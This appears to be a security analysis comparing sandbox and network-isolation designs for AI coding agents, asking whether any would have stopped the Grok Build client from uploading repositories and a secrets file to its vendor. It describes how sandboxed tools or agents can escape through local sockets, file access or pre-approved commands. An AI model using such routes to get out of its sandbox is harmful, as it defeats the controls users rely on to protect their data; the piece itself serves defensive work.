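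Khan offers two ways to stop a forgotten tool from bypassing the gate to reach the network. One puts the tools and the gate in a private network with no outside connection. The other attaches small programs to the Linux kernel to block every network destination except the gate. This second method needs no separate network and covers both connections and connectionless messages. For shared files and local messages, Khan added system-call limits. A test program escaped through all three local channels tried without these limits, and through none with them.

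Either network method would also confine a client run inside it, but the user would have to add a relay so that the client could reach a cloud model, and decide what traffic the relay may carry.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes options ranging from a sandbox around individual commands to a separate virtual machine. The built-in sandbox restricts shell commands through the operating system, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and Anthropic says that child processes inherit these restrictions. Anthropic's setup instructions also describe an optional Linux filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which local programs use to exchange messages. Without that filter, a sandboxed command might be able to get a program outside the sandbox to read a file for it.

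The sandbox restricts both file and network access because each restriction depends on the other. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access could send out private keys, while one with open file access could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Anthropic tells users to run the entire Claude Code process in a container or in its sandbox runtime if they want the file tools, local tool servers and hooks to be under the same restrictions as shell commands. The sandbox runtime is a separate open-source package that applies those restrictions to any program. Running the whole process this way also restricts any client code that might upload files. However, the built-in network proxy checks only the hostname and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic describes how users who need to inspect the contents can substitute another proxy.

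OpenAI turns on Codex's sandbox by default, and on Linux the sandbox has used Landlock. It covers only local commands, and *ParseGap* showed that a command approved in advance can run outside it.

The table compares the designs as their developers describe or deploy them. A sandbox or container hides secrets.env from the processes inside it only if its rules restrict access to that file.

| Design | Model's tool calls | Shell children that outlive a call | Helpers the client starts | Client's own uploader |
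|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer | Yes, inside the tools' container | Should; not tested | No, unless they run as tools in that container | No |
| YoloFS | Shell commands; file access only | Yes, for file access | No | No |
| KAIROS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it releases traffic to the model's provider |
| SoundGate with a network limit | Network actions of confined tools | Yes, if they start inside the limit | Only if the user confines them too | Only if the user confines the client |
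| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Shell commands | Yes | No | No |
| Codex's sandbox | Local commands, unless approved to run outside | Should; OpenAI does not say | No for tool servers | No |
| Whole client in a container or sandbox runtime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for files; by host name for the network |

A system that confines only tool execution does not cover the last two columns, however well it judges what the tools do. ShellPlan has the same limit. AgentBouncer and YoloFS could probably cover more if a user enclosed the client as well, but neither team measured this. Enclosing the client would also change what the systems have to decide. AgentBouncer's judge assesses each access in light of a tool call, and a background upload has no tool call associated with it.

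### Would any of them have stopped the Grok Build upload?

A sandbox around shell commands would not have affected the upload by version 0.2.93 of Grok Build, because the client collected and sent the repository without running a command for the model. AgentBouncer and YoloFS, connected to the agent's tools in the usual way, would have missed the upload for the same reason.

Running the whole client in a container with a list of permitted hosts would have stopped some uploads. cereblab saw the client send pieces of a 3 GB repository directly to Google's storage, which a list naming only xAI's host would have blocked. But the git bundles and the 12 GB repository went to the same host as the conversation, so the user could not have blocked that host without losing access to the model.

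KAIROS would have released those uploads too, but the user could have found the bundle afterwards in its decrypted log. It would have held the transfers to Google for a decision unless the policy listed Google as a trusted destination. Its check for sensitive text would probably have missed a password inside a bundle, since Git compresses the files.

A limit on request size could not have separated the two channels either. The largest request in the 12 GB run's conversation was about 60 KB, and the bundle from cereblab's second project was only 32 KB. Any limit low enough to stop that bundle would also have stopped the model from working. A cap on total data sent would have caught the 5 GiB upload, but most projects are far smaller.

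That leaves the option of hiding the file from the client. Let *F* be the contents of the project files that the client can read, and *H* every older version that it can recover from Git. An upload can include anything in *F* ∪ *H*, so the password in secrets.env is safe only if

password ∉ *F* ∪ *H*.

Blocking access to secrets.env removes the password from *F*, but any committed version of the file remains in the Git history, *H*, which Grok Build's bundle included. The user could also block the Git database, but then the agent could not compare versions or commit its work.

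### Choosing what to protect, and whom to trust

A more practical approach is to give the client a clean copy. The user exports the current files without secrets.env, creates a new Git repository from them and gives the agent access to nothing else. The tests can use a dummy password. This protects the real password from any uploader, including ones nobody has discovered, because the password is not there to send, but the rest of the code can still reach the vendor. The agent also loses the project's history, which often explains why the code is the way it is, and someone has to bring the finished changes back into the real repository. The user also has to search the copy carefully for the password, which might appear in a log or a test file.

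To keep the code from being uploaded too, the user can filter traffic by path, the part of a web address after the host's name. Grok Build sent its conversation and its uploads to different paths, so a proxy that decrypted the traffic could have allowed the conversation and blocked the uploads. Allowing only the paths the model needs is safest, because a list of forbidden paths would miss any new upload path the vendor added. The proxy works only if the client accepts its certificate, as Grok Build did, and if a firewall forces all traffic through it. Whoever runs the proxy can read every conversation and login token. The vendor could still send the repository over the conversation's path, where the proxy would have to recognise it by its contents.

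A switch provided by the vendor takes far less effort. The local setting that wetlink tested stopped Grok Build's repository uploads, but Grok Build itself enforces that setting. Users must know the setting exists and check it again after each update. xAI's remote switch required no action from users but left xAI in control.

Because Grok Build's code is open source, users can remove the uploader and build the client themselves. The release has more than 800,000 lines, so few people will check all of it, and most would rely on other reviewers. One commenter under cereblab's write-up announced a community version that is meant to send no secrets to xAI. Anyone who installs it trusts its maintainers instead of xAI, though outsiders can inspect their changes. As long as the client uses xAI's model, any file the agent reads still goes to xAI.

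Running the model on the user's own machines removes that last connection and makes it possible to cut the client off from the internet. The user has to do both, because Grok Build's uploader kept working when the model did not. Together, these steps give the strongest protection of the options here, for code as well as passwords. They require suitable hardware, someone to maintain it and a model whose developer lets others run it. Tasks that install packages or look up documentation will also need local copies of those resources or a controlled exception to the internet block.

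| Measure | Effect on the uploads cereblab captured | Main cost | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container with a list of permitted hosts | Blocks only those sent straight to Google | Setting up the container and the list | The vendor, with everything sent to its host |
| Clean copy without secrets or old history | They go ahead, without the password | Preparing the copy and moving changes back | Whoever searched the copy; the vendor, with the code |
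| Proxy that allows only the model's paths | Blocks them | Certificate, firewall and upkeep | The proxy's operator; the vendor, not to mix the channels |
| Vendor's local switch | Blocks repository snapshots | Finding it and rechecking after updates | The vendor's client |
| Client built from public code, uploader removed | Prevents them | Reviewing and rebuilding each version | Reviewers and whoever builds the client |
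| Self-hosted model with no internet access | Blocks them | Hardware, maintenance and a narrower choice of models | Whoever runs the machines; the software that isolates the client |

For a developer mainly worried about one database password, the clean copy gives the most protection for the effort, because it requires no knowledge of how the client works. A company that must keep its source code private also needs to control the network. To keep using a cloud model, it can combine the copy with an inspecting proxy, but the vendor will still see any code the model reads.
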